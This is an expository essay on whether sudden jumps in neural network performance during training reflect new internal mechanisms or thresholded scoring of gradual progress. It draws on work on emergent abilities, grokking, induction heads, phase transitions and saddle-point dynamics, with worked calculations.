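# Sudden jumps in neural network training: tests for internal reorganization and for thresholded readout of gradual progress

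## How gradual improvement can look like a sudden jump

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights through a long series of small corrections. The network's score on a particular task, such as adding four-digit numbers, sometimes stays near zero for most of training and then rises quickly.

Some of these jumps may come from internal reorganization, a change in which computation the network uses for the task. Others may come from a thresholded readout, in which the network improves steadily but its score stays near zero until the improvement passes some level. Both processes can produce the same curve, so telling them apart takes a measurement for which they predict different results. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and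 colleagues (2026) concluded that the choice of score accounts for some reported jumps but not all, and left open which jumps in behaviour reflect a change of mechanism.

### Weights, loss and attention heads

At each training step, the network processes a small batch of examples. An algorithm then computes the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs were, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, so a probability of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.51, 0.95 gives 0.05, and 1 gives 0. Researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training so that they can later test the network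 as it was at those points.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text and updates these lists layer by layer. Its multi-layer perceptrons work on each position separately, while its attention heads carry information from one position to another. For each position, a head computes what proportion of information to take from that position and from each earlier one. These proportions add up to one and form the head's attention pattern. The head then combines information from the positions in those proportions and adds the result to the current position's list.

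Studies of sudden jumps often examine induction heads, a kind of attention head whose behavior is simple enough to check. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two heads in different layers produce this behavior. A head in an earlier layer copies into each position some information about the previous token, so the position of "sat" contains information about "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head attends to that position and raises the probability of "sat". The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones the model has never seen together, so a repeated random sequence is a clean test for it.

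Grokking is generalization that arrives long after a network has fitted its training examples. The best-known example is in *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), where a small transformer was trained on half of all possible equations for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of those equations right in under a thousand steps, but needed close to a million to do as well on the other half.

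### How steady gains produce a late jump

The case for thresholded readout comes from a dispute about how abilities change with model size. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extending the trend from the smaller ones. On a benchmark of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, where the score rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, answered that the scoring rule could have produced these jumps.

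Their argument assumes that the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. For concreteness, they wrote this loss as a power law, (N/c)^α, where N is the number of weights, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one, though they did not insist on that form. The support comes from work on scaling laws, which finds that average loss follows such curves over a wide range of model sizes.

If the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gave to the correct token, then p equals exp(−loss). As the loss falls smoothly, p rises smoothly towards 1.

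Then comes the score. Suppose the correct answer is L tokens long and the benchmark gives a point only if every token is right. If the chance of getting each token right is p, and the tokens are independent of one another, the chance of earning the point is p^L. Take an answer of 10 tokens:

| Chance of each token being right (p) | Loss per token | Wrong tokens in 10, on average | Exact-match accuracy (p^10) |
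|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 4 | 0.006 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Only the last column shows an apparent jump from being unable to do the task to being able to do it. The loss falls most between p = 0.6 and p = 0.7, where exact match gains about two percentage points. Raising p by one percentage point adds about 0.1 points of exact-match accuracy at p = 0.6 and about 6 points at p = 0.95.

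Nothing in the table is discontinuous, though. The logarithm of p^10 is −10 times the loss, so exact-match accuracy on a logarithmic axis is the loss curve turned upside down and stretched tenfold. It looks like a sudden jump partly because of the linear axis and partly because of two features of how people run evaluations, both of which Schaeffer and colleagues included in their account. The first is the small number of test questions. With 100 questions, the lowest score above zero is 1 per cent, and a model whose true accuracy is 0.6 per cent will score exactly zero a little more than half the time. The second is the small number of model sizes tested. OpenAI's public interface offered four GPT-3 sizes at the time, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, and a lot of gradual change can occur between them.

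The score on a multiple-choice question can also jump when the model improves gradually, even though the answer is a single choice and nothing compounds. The usual score is 1 if the model gives the correct option its highest probability and 0 otherwise. With two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51 moves the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for such a question is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the correct option, only falls from 0.26 to 0.24. Wei and colleagues had already considered the compounding effect. They granted that exact match on long answers can disguise small gains, and found on six BIG-Bench tasks that loss improved at model sizes where the scores were still near random. But they called this an incomplete explanation at best, because jumps also appear on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. Schaeffer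 and colleagues replied, in effect, that classification scores have a threshold of their own. That is right for a single question, but a score averaged over hundreds of questions jumps only if many of them cross the threshold at about the same model size, and the argument does not explain why they would.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives a general explanation in which a benchmark reports only whether a continuous hidden score has passed a cutoff.

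I would question the first premise most. The argument needs the loss on one task's answers to fall smoothly, but scaling laws describe loss averaged over all kinds of text, which can fall smoothly even when its parts do not. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves cite a proposal by Michaud and others that networks learn many discrete subtasks. Barez and colleagues point out that if these subtasks differ in how often they occur in the data, the network may learn each one abruptly while the total loss declines evenly. The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, but this matters less. If some questions are easier than others, average accuracy is higher than p^L, but the curve keeps its general shape.

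### Three experiments

Since scaling laws cannot settle whether loss on a given task falls smoothly, the evidence has to come from the tasks.

Schaeffer and colleagues began with arithmetic, where the claims about GPT-3 were most prominent. They had the GPT-3 models multiply two 2-digit numbers and add two 4-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When they scored the outputs by exact match, accuracy jumped as model size increased for answers of four or five digits. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the correct answer. By this measure, performance improved smoothly with size. Because the outputs were identical, the difference between the two curves must come from the metrics.

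They also enlarged the test sets. This is a better experiment than the rescoring, I think it is fair to say, since the two explanations part ways on it: a small model that simply cannot add should stay at chance however many questions it gets, while a model far down the curve of p^L should turn out to have a small, positive accuracy. Every model in the family scored above chance on both tasks. And accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers grew longer, with edit distance growing roughly in proportion to length, as the formulas predict. (At p = 0.9, a 1-token answer is right 90 per cent of the time, a 5-token answer 59 per cent.)

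The second experiment covered far more tasks with much less control. It used results from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of over 200 benchmarks for language models, which cover many combinations of task, scoring rule and model family. To find jumps automatically, Schaeffer and colleagues used an existing "emergence score". This is the difference between a model family's best and worst results, made negative if the best result came from a smaller model than the worst, and divided by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes (the square root of the median squared change). One large jump among small changes gives a high score. Of the 39 preferred scoring rules for BIG-Bench tasks, at most 5 showed any jumps by this measure. In a separate list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had annotated by hand, jumps appeared under 4 of the 39 rules, and two rules, multiple-choice grade and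 exact string match, accounted for more than 92 per cent of the cases.

That 92 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper does not compare it with how many tasks use each rule, and the tasks scored by exact match may also be the ones where ability does arrive abruptly. To address this objection, the researchers rescored tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under multiple-choice grade, using the Brier score instead, and the jumps disappeared. They could do this only for LaMDA, whose outputs BIG-Bench had made available. Other model families with reported jumps, including PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla, were private.

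They raised a statistical worry as well. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families, someone searching for a curve with a jump in it has a great many to look through, and chance alone may supply a few. (The paper puts the number of combinations at around a million; its own figures multiply to about 88,000. The point survives.)

In their third experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce abrupt new abilities in image models, where, as far as they knew, nobody had reported any. Autoencoders learned to compress and reconstruct photographs, and their average squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then scored each network by the share of test images with an error below a fixed cutoff. For suitable cutoffs, this score stayed flat and then rose sharply. They got a similar effect from a convolutional network reading handwritten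 digits, by giving credit only when it classified every image in a set correctly, and from transformers classifying handwritten characters in sequences of up to five.

The image experiments show that a threshold is enough to create a jump from smooth improvement. They are not evidence that any particular jump in a language model arose this way, and the paper doesn't claim that they are. The work persuaded many people, and Schaeffer and colleagues received an Outstanding Paper award for it at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Some of the publicity went further than the paper did. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer said that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. In the limitations section of the published article, Schaeffer and colleagues write that language models may well have emergent abilities and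 that their claim covers some previously reported ones. They also allow that the two accounts could both be true, with some abilities appearing abruptly and others only seeming to.

According to Quanta Magazine (2024), other scientists said the work does not fully dispel emergence, and both Wei and the computer scientist Boaz Barak wrote replies to it. Schaeffer and Koyejo later worked on *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), which starts from the observation that researchers can predict training loss well but specific abilities much less well.

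### From model size to training time

All of this evidence compares finished models of different sizes, whereas a jump during training is a change in one network between checkpoints. Schaeffer and colleagues make this distinction in an appendix on grokking, which is studied by following a single model over training steps and concerns a gap between its training and test performance, usually on toy problems. Two GPT-3 models of different sizes never shared any weights, so the difference between them is not a change that one network went through, as it would be between step 10,000 and step 20,000 of a single run.

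Most of the argument also applies to training. If the training step t replaces the model size N, exact-match accuracy is still roughly p(t)^L, and the same points about long answers and small test sets follow. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) applies the objection to training in this way, and contrasts nonlinear scores with "abrupt internal reorganizations". Researchers can also add points to the curve more easily, because saving more checkpoints takes far fewer resources than training more models of intermediate size.

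The premise that loss falls smoothly does not carry over so easily to a single training run. Scaling laws describe how well finished models of various sizes perform, and they don't constrain how one network's loss on one task changes during training. Grokking shows how badly the premise can fail. In the experiments of Power and colleagues, the answer to each equation is a single token, so the jump in accuracy can't come from requiring several tokens to be correct at once. The loss on unseen equations, which reflects changes in the probability of the right answer even when accuracy doesn't change, did not fall steadily either. In the modular division run, it rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and only then began to fall. If something in that network was improving steadily throughout, it was not the probability of the right answer, and finding it would require examining the network's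 internals.

The scoring experiments examined only outputs, which can change smoothly even when a network completely changes its method. Suppose a network starts with a crude shortcut that gets each token right 60 per cent of the time, and slowly builds a proper algorithm that gets each token right 95 per cent of the time. Suppose too that its output probabilities are a blend of the two, and that the algorithm's share grows evenly from 0 to 1. Then the per-token accuracy p rises evenly from 0.6 to 0.95, and the network passes through every row of the table above. Exact match appears to jump, and rescoring with partial credit removes the jump, as it did for GPT-3, even though the network ends up using a different computation from the one it began with.

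## What counts as an internal reorganization

The network in the last example replaces one method with another at a steady rate over the whole of training. Whether it went through a "phase transition" depends on what the phrase means, and researchers use it for at least three claims. Here, "fast change" means that some quantity inside the network changed quickly compared with the time before the change. "New mechanism" means that the network now uses a different set of components to compute the answer. "Physicist's transition", the strictest of the three, means a change that becomes sharper without limit as the system grows. Internal reorganization, the alternative explanation to thresholded readout, refers only to the new-mechanism claim.

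Papers do not always make clear which claim they intend. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied how BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, acquires grammar. They use "phase transition" interchangeably with "break", "breakthrough" and "emergence" for any sudden change within a brief window of training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write that induction heads "form abruptly during a phase transition", which describes both a fast change and a new mechanism. Barez and colleagues apply the phrase to qualitative shifts in behaviour or internals, and say they do not assume these happen together or discontinuously. The slowly blending network went through a phase transition by their usage, but not by the stricter rule in *From Approximation to Emergence*, under which the phrase is useful only with a measurable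 statistic that changes more sharply as width, data or compute grows.

### How fast is fast

Each training step moves the weights by a small amount, so nothing in a network changes instantly. Whether a change looks like a jump or a gradual rise depends on the time scale at which it is viewed. A definition of abruptness therefore has to compare the duration of the change with something, and the natural comparison is how long training ran before the change began.

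Take a quantity that starts on a low plateau and ends on a high one. Let t10 be the training step at which it has completed 10 per cent of its total rise, and t90 the step at which it has completed 90 per cent. The width of the change is t90 − t10, the wait is t10, and

abruptness ratio = (t90 − t10) / t10.

A lower ratio means a more abrupt change. A rise that takes 500 steps has a ratio of 0.01 if it begins after 50,000 steps, and a ratio of 2 if it begins after 250. The 10 and 90 per cent marks are conventions, and no particular ratio separates abrupt changes from smooth ones.

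Some well-known cases are less abrupt than their descriptions suggest. Barez and colleagues put the formation of induction heads, in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. If those figures mark the start and end of the rise, it took about as long as the training before it. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes a "significant phase transition" in Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. Over that stretch, the model's accuracy on a test of English grammar rose from near chance to above 90 per cent. The stretch was about 30 times as long as the training before it, so the change was not fast, though new mechanisms may well have formed during it.

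*From Approximation to Emergence* defines the grokking delay as the step at which test accuracy reaches some level, divided by the step at which training accuracy reached it. The delay is roughly 1,000 for the division task of Power and colleagues. Test accuracy that climbed evenly for a million steps would give the same delay as test accuracy that stayed flat and then jumped at the end, so the delay is not evidence of a fast change.

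The abruptness ratio also limits what compounding over many tokens can explain. Suppose again that an answer has 10 tokens, each independent and equally likely to be right. Exact-match accuracy reaches 10 per cent when the loss per token is 0.23 and 90 per cent when it is about 0.0105, so the loss has to fall 22-fold. If the loss is inversely proportional to the number of steps, the rise takes 21 times as long as the wait before it. For a ratio of 1, the loss must fall 22-fold while the step count doubles, which requires a power law with an exponent of about −4.5. The length of the answer makes no difference, since a longer answer lowers both losses by the same factor. Compounding can therefore hide progress for a long time, but with an ordinary power law the rise that follows is slow and looks like a jump mainly on a logarithmic time axis. By contrast, the result on a single question with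 a pass-or-fail cutoff can flip in one step.

The measure of training progress also matters. Counting steps or tokens gives the same ratio when all batches are the same size, but other measures may not. Chen and colleagues replotted their curves against the overall magnitude of the weights instead of the step count, and the breaks remained.

### What the gaps between checkpoints hide

Researchers usually examine a network's internals only at checkpoints saved during training. If the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, a change that takes 900 steps can fall entirely between two of them, and the plotted curve is then the same as for a change that takes 9 steps.

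A gap therefore gives only an upper limit on the width, and that limit is more useful when the wait is longer. With a gap of 1,000 steps, the ratio of width to wait is at most 0.02 for a jump around step 50,000, but the limit rises to 1 for a jump around step 1,000, which rules out very little.

Actual checkpoint schedules vary a lot in how long each gap is relative to the training before it. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) examines Pythia models at 27 checkpoints: step 0, the powers of two up to 512, then 1,000, 3,000, 13,000 and every 10,000 steps up to 143,000. Each gap between powers of two equals the number of steps already trained. The gap from 3,000 to 13,000 is more than three times that number, and the last gap is less than a tenth of it. A full Pythia run covers about 286 billion tokens, or 2 million a step. If these models formed induction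 heads over the same range of tokens as those of Olsson and colleagues, which is not certain, the process would run from about step 1,250 to step 2,500. A researcher using this schedule would then find no induction heads at step 1,000 and fully formed ones at step 3,000.

Statistical methods for finding the jump do not solve this problem. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) runs change-point detection, which looks for the place where a series of measurements shifts, on an OPT language model at steps 100, 350, 1,250 and so on up to 30,800. It assigns each shift to one checkpoint and interprets that checkpoint as the iteration at which a qualitative transition occurred. But steps 350 and 1,250 are 900 steps apart, and a shift between them could have occurred at any step in that interval or been spread across all of it.

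Chen and colleagues date a break by finding the step t that maximizes

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

which is the gain in a measure f over the next Δ steps minus its gain over the previous Δ. Where they lack a checkpoint, they estimate the missing value from its neighbours, for example the loss at 50,000 steps from the checkpoints at 45,000 and 55,000. That smooths over whatever happened in between. The formula also returns an answer for any curve, including a gently bending one, so it can date a break but cannot show that there was one.

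Dense checkpoints fix the problem, but placing ten of them inside a change with a ratio of 0.1 requires gaps of about 1 per cent of the steps so far, which means around 500 checkpoints between step 1,000 and step 143,000. It takes fewer checkpoints to find the jump on a coarse schedule, go back to the last checkpoint before it, and repeat that stretch with the same data in the same order, saving every few steps.

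### When is a mechanism new?

The new-mechanism claim does not depend on speed, but testing it requires deciding when two mechanisms are the same. Barez and colleagues describe two kinds of change. Sometimes the algorithm persists while the components that carry it out change, as when one attention head takes over a job from another. In other cases the components stay but their job changes, as when induction heads turn into heads that carry a compact representation of the task shown in the prompt. Only the second kind counts as internal reorganization, because it changes the computation. A test therefore needs some account of what the components compute at each checkpoint, as well as a list of which ones matter.

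A workable definition is that a network reorganizes on a task between two checkpoints if most of its correct answers at the later checkpoint depend on a computation that most of its correct answers at the earlier checkpoint did not depend on. An answer depends on a computation if the network would no longer get it right without that computation. The choice of "most" as the threshold is a convention, like the 10 and 90 per cent marks.

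*From Approximation to Emergence* uses a related term, "mechanistic emergence", for an ability that follows from an internal mechanism qualitatively different from the one in smaller models. It requires a feature or circuit that predicts the ability, an intervention that removes it, another that restores it, and a mathematical model that predicts the threshold. It gives examples of qualitatively different mechanisms, such as induction heads, but no criterion for identifying them.

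### The physicist's transition

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) explain the strict sense in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, where they analyse how a small attention network learns to copy the previous token. They describe the network by an order parameter m, a number that distinguishes one regime from another and here measures how strongly the attention pattern copies. The control parameter they vary is the amount of training data. The probability that the network has a given m is proportional to exp(−Λ·s(m)), where the function s(m) depends on the data and Λ grows with the size of the system.

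Suppose weak copying and strong copying are the two lowest-cost options, and their costs differ by 0.01. With Λ = 100, the lower-cost option is 2.7 times as likely as the other. With Λ = 10,000, it is about 2.7 × 10^43 times as likely. As the amount of data grows, strong copying becomes the lower-cost option. A small system shifts gradually from weak to strong copying over a wide range of data, while a large one switches within a range that shrinks in proportion to 1/Λ. The switch becomes a true discontinuity only at infinite size. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) states that phase transitions "cannot take place in finite systems". Every real network is finite, so the claim of a phase transition is about a trend across networks of growing size, and no single training run can establish it.

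A crossover is a rapid change that stays smooth however large the system gets. Lavie and colleagues find one in a version of their network with linear attention, which omits the step that makes the attention proportions add up to one. Its attention shifts from averaging over all positions to copying one, and the shift can be sharp, but there is no phase transition at that point. A phase transition, in turn, need not involve a jump in value. In a second-order transition, the order parameter is zero up to a critical point and then grows continuously. Lavie and colleagues also point out that knowing how long each stage of learning takes isn't enough to tell transitions from crossovers, because both have definite timescales.

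Few uses of "phase transition" in machine learning meet this standard. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) reports that the connections between neurons undergo a second-order transition early in training, but that this transition gradually diminishes in larger models. If model size is the relevant size, the transition should instead become sharper. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* cites a caution from a review of statistical physics in deep learning by Bahri and colleagues that training happens far from thermal equilibrium, so the phrase works as a metaphor.

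### Cases that separate the claims

Three imaginary networks show that a fast change and a new mechanism need not go together.

One is the slow blend described earlier, which ends with a new mechanism although nothing inside it changes fast.

In another case, an attention head already copies the right token, but only weakly. Without the head, the network gives the right token a probability of 0.01. The head adds 1 to that token's score before scores are converted to probabilities, which raises the probability to about 0.03. Then, within 500 steps late in training, the head's contribution grows from 1 to 8, and the probability rises to 0.97. Performance jumps on any reasonable metric, but the network still uses the same mechanism. An internal threshold, past which growing parts of the network reinforce one another, could cause this sudden growth.

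The last network contains two finished mechanisms, a memorized table of sums and a general algorithm for addition. A later component selects which mechanism's answer to pass on, and over 200 training steps it switches from the table to the algorithm. The switch corrects the network's answers on sums missing from the table and leaves its other answers unchanged.

| Imaginary network | Fast internal change? | New mechanism in use? | Partial-credit score | Exact match on long answers |
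|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm slowly replaces shortcut | No | Yes | Smooth | Apparent jump |
| Faint copying head quickly strengthens | Yes | No | Jump | Jump |
| Quick switch, sums in the table | Yes | Yes | Flat | Flat |
| Quick switch, other sums | Yes | Yes | Jump | Jump |

The table omits transitions in the physicist's sense because each row describes one network of one size. The strengthened head and the switch on unfamiliar sums produce the same scores, so even a jump that remains after rescoring does not establish a new mechanism.

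### What makes a test informative

A test bears on a jump only if the two explanations predict different results. In terms of probability, a result multiplies the odds of reorganization against thresholded readout by

P(result if reorganization) / P(result if thresholded readout).

A steep accuracy curve is about equally likely under internal reorganization and thresholded readout, so observing one barely changes the odds between them. A result with a probability of 0.8 under reorganization and 0.1 under thresholded readout multiplies the odds in favor of reorganization by 8.

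The table below gives the predictions of two explanations, each in its purest form. One is that a new mechanism forms quickly at the jump, and the other is that a single mechanism improves steadily but is measured by a score with a threshold.

| Test | New mechanism forms quickly | One mechanism improves steadily |
|---|---|---|
| Rescoring with a continuous metric, which gives partial credit | Jumps too | Rises smoothly |
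| Progress measure: a number from the internals that tracks a mechanism as it forms | Near zero at first, then rises before or at the jump | Well above zero early, rises steadily through the jump |
| Several continuous internal measures | Bend at the same step | No shared bend |
| Ablation (removing components) and patching (inserting values from another checkpoint) | Different computations matter before and after | The same computation matters throughout |
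| Changing the architecture or data | Blocking the mechanism prevents the jump | The jump moves with the rate of improvement |
| Weight movement and curvature of the loss | Burst or spike at the jump | Nothing special at the jump |
| Local learning coefficient: how quickly the volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as the permitted loss falls | Shifts at the jump | Drifts, if it changes |
| Loss barrier: a rise in loss on the straight line between two sets of weights | Possible between checkpoints on either side | None expected |
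| Larger problems or networks | Sharpens without limit only if it is also a physicist's transition | Internal change gets no sharper |

Some of these tests give stronger evidence when positive than when negative. Barez and colleagues note that a loss barrier between two checkpoints suggests that they use different mechanisms, but checkpoints without a barrier may still use different ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a barrier appears in 40 per cent of real reorganizations and 2 per cent of other cases. Finding one then multiplies the odds of reorganization by 20, while finding none multiplies them by about 0.6.

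A progress measure that rises before the score is consistent with both internal reorganization and thresholded readout, because gradual improvement hidden by a threshold also begins before the score rises. The two explanations differ on whether the mechanism was already at work near the start of training and whether its growth changes pace.

Both explanations can also be true of the same jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a model that gradually learns several prerequisites and combines them into a new circuit, while the benchmark reports only a pass or a fail. On such a network, rescoring shows gradual progress and ablation shows that the model relies on a new circuit. These results are compatible because rescoring, shared bends and bursts of weight movement test for a fast change, while ablation and patching test for a new mechanism.

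## Thresholds inside the network

An internal threshold, like the one that may have strengthened the imaginary copying head, lets smoothly growing parts produce a jump. Researchers may describe this as either a sudden change or gradual progress, and correct plots can support both descriptions.

### Two weights that need each other

Take a network with only two weights, a and b, whose output is their product. The correct output is 1, and the loss is (1 − ab)²/2. Gradient flow is an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps, in which each weight moves downhill at a speed equal to the slope of the loss:

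da/dt = b(1 − ab)

db/dt = a(1 − ab)

The speed of each weight is proportional to the size of the other, so if both start tiny, both barely move. If they start equal, they stay equal, and the product s = ab obeys

ds/dt = (a² + b²)(1 − s) = 2s(1 − s).

Under this equation, ln(s/(1 − s)) rises at a constant rate of 2. It equals −9.2 at s = 0.0001, −2.2 at s = 0.1 and 2.2 at s = 0.9. The product therefore takes about 3.5 units of time to rise from 0.0001 to 0.1, and another 2.2 to reach 0.9. At a learning rate of 0.001, a unit of time is about 1,000 training steps. The loss falls from 0.50 to 0.41 in the first period and to 0.005 by the end of the second. A starting value 100 times smaller lengthens the first period by 2.3 units and does not change the second.

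During the wait, the product s grows about 7.4-fold in each unit of time, from 0.0001 to 0.0007, then 0.005, then 0.04. The curve looks flat on a linear axis but is a straight, rising line on a logarithmic one.

How abrupt the jump is depends strongly on the number of weights in the product. The table gives the same calculation for one weight that has to reach 1, two equal weights, and three equal weights. The last column gives the abruptness ratio (the rise divided by the wait).

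| Weights multiplied together | Starting product | Wait until 0.1 | Rise from 0.1 to 0.9 | Abruptness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 21 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 19.5 | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 98 | 2.0 | 0.02 |

A single weight moves fastest at the very start, so it has no plateau. Adding a second weight puts a wait before the rise without changing how long the rise takes. That wait grows only logarithmically as the starting size shrinks. For the rise to last 0.01 times as long as the wait, the product of the two weights would have to start at about 10^−192. Three weights reach that ratio easily because each one's early speed is proportional to the square of its size, so halving the starting weights doubles the wait.

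### Plateaus as saddle points

At a = b = 0 the loss has no slope in any direction. It falls if the weights move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they do so with opposite signs. This is a saddle point, and a network that starts near one leaves it slowly. If the loss curves downwards in some direction, the saddle is called strict. Noise or small perturbations let training escape a strict saddle efficiently, according to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), but the time spent near a saddle can still take up most of the training time.

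With three weights the saddle isn't strict, because all the second derivatives are zero at the origin. The surface is therefore flat to a higher order. Moving each weight by 0.01 from the origin in the downhill direction lowers the loss by about 0.0001 with two weights and by about 0.000001 with three.

A larger network can pass several saddles in turn, which is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to work by Saxe and others on deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with no nonlinear step between them. These networks learn different patterns in the data at different rates. In a two-layer network, the learned strength s of a pattern with strength λ grows roughly as ds/dt = 2s(λ − s). If s starts at 0.0001, it rises between times 3.5 and 5.7 for a pattern of strength 1, and between times 11.3 and 20 for a pattern of strength 0.25. Between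 the two rises, the network stays near a saddle where it has learned the first pattern and almost nothing of the second.

Nonlinear networks can do something similar. In *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026), a very small perceptron fits 100 data points over two million steps of gradient descent. Its weights first approach a degenerate region, which produces a plateau, then become nearly optimal, and finally drift to an overfitted solution.

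### Holding parts of an induction circuit fixed

Induction heads are a natural place to look for this effect, because finding the right position and copying the token there are each useless without the other. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* by intervening on training.

Researchers trained small attention-only transformers, with two layers of eight heads, on a matching game. Each sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image of the same character as one of the first two. The network had to give that character's label. Labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so memorizing which character had which label did not help. With 50 characters and five labels, the loss fell to a plateau where the network guessed between the sequence's two labels and was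 right 50 per cent of the time. The loss then dropped suddenly, accuracy reached 99.99 per cent, and induction heads formed in the second layer. The networks also did well on characters and pairs of labels not used in training.

To find out what caused the drop, Singh and colleagues used a technique they call clamping. At every training step they overwrote certain internal values with the ones a perfected part would produce, and let the rest of the network learn around them. (Freezing the weights of a trained first layer didn't work well as a substitute. Networks from different random starts store the same information in different directions, and a second layer learned much more slowly on top of a first layer taken from another network.)

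A toy model told them what to expect. Three vectors had to multiply together to a target, much like the three weights above. When all three learned at once, there was a long plateau and a drop. When Singh and colleagues held one vector at its final value the plateau shortened, and with two held the loss fell along a smooth exponential curve from the start. Clamping the transformer, which they had cut down to a single second-layer head, gave much the same pattern:

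| Parts clamped to perfection | Parts left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Similar |
| Whole first layer | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Small plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
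| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Close to exponential |

One study concluded that three interacting subcircuits determine how the jump unfolds. One subcircuit, in the first layer, attends to the previous token and copies it forward. Another matches the current token to the correct earlier position, and a third copies the label from that position to the output. Earlier accounts had mostly focused on how the network finds the correct position and assumed that copying was easy.

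The first-layer clamp makes the task somewhat easier than a perfect first layer alone would, because it also untangles information that the second layer would normally have to separate. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The plateau remained even with this help, which is if anything better evidence that matching and copying interact.

The network formed several induction heads, and their contributions added up. Removing any one of them from the trained network barely reduced accuracy, except for the strongest, whose removal lowered it by about one percentage point. The network got 98 per cent of sequences right with only that head, and also with only the other seven. Barez and colleagues attribute the sharp transition to the combined effect of many heads that each develop gradually. But Singh and colleagues also trained networks with only one second-layer head active from the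 beginning, and each of these still showed a plateau and a drop, somewhat later than the full network. The interaction within a single head's circuit is therefore enough to produce the jump, and having several heads makes it come sooner.

Adding character classes or labels to the data delayed the full network's jump, and the delays fit this account. With the other subcircuits clamped, adding classes slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding labels greatly slowed copying but not matching. The main clamping results held for five random starts, although in some unclamped runs the jump came no later with 15 labels than with 10.

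### Cliffs in attention

Simplified models of attention, described by a few equations, show how the threshold arises. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) use a task in which the input is a sequence of T random d-dimensional vectors and the answer is a fixed matrix applied to the last one. The model has to learn both the matrix and to attend to the last position. It begins by attending equally to all positions, so the last vector gets only 1/T of the total attention weight.

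Training reduces to two quantities, w (how well the weights align with the correct matrix) and Δa (the extra attention score of the last position). Both start at zero. At first Δa receives no training signal, because better attention doesn't lower the loss while w is zero. So w initially grows in proportion to time and Δa in proportion to time squared, until the two reinforce each other and the loss drops sharply. The length of the plateau before the drop is roughly proportional to T√d, apart from a logarithmic factor, so doubling the sequence length T slightly more than doubles the plateau. If the relevant vector appears B times in the sequence, the plateau is about B times shorter. Two-layer transformers trained on a harder version of the task also jumped, though their plateau length grew with about the 0.8 power of T and the 1.3 power of d.

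Attention may also have the three-way product built in. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) reduces a simplified attention model to dv/dt ∝ v², where v is the common size of the query, key and value weights for one feature (which determine what a head looks for, where it finds it and what it copies). The same equation applies at each later plateau, with the next feature in place of the last. Under sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favours flat regions of the loss, the equation becomes dv/dt ∝ v(v − c), where c is a small positive constant. Taken literally, this makes c a true threshold, because the feature shrinks when v is below c and grows when v is above it. Ordinary gradient descent has no such threshold, and the two-weight product grows from the start.

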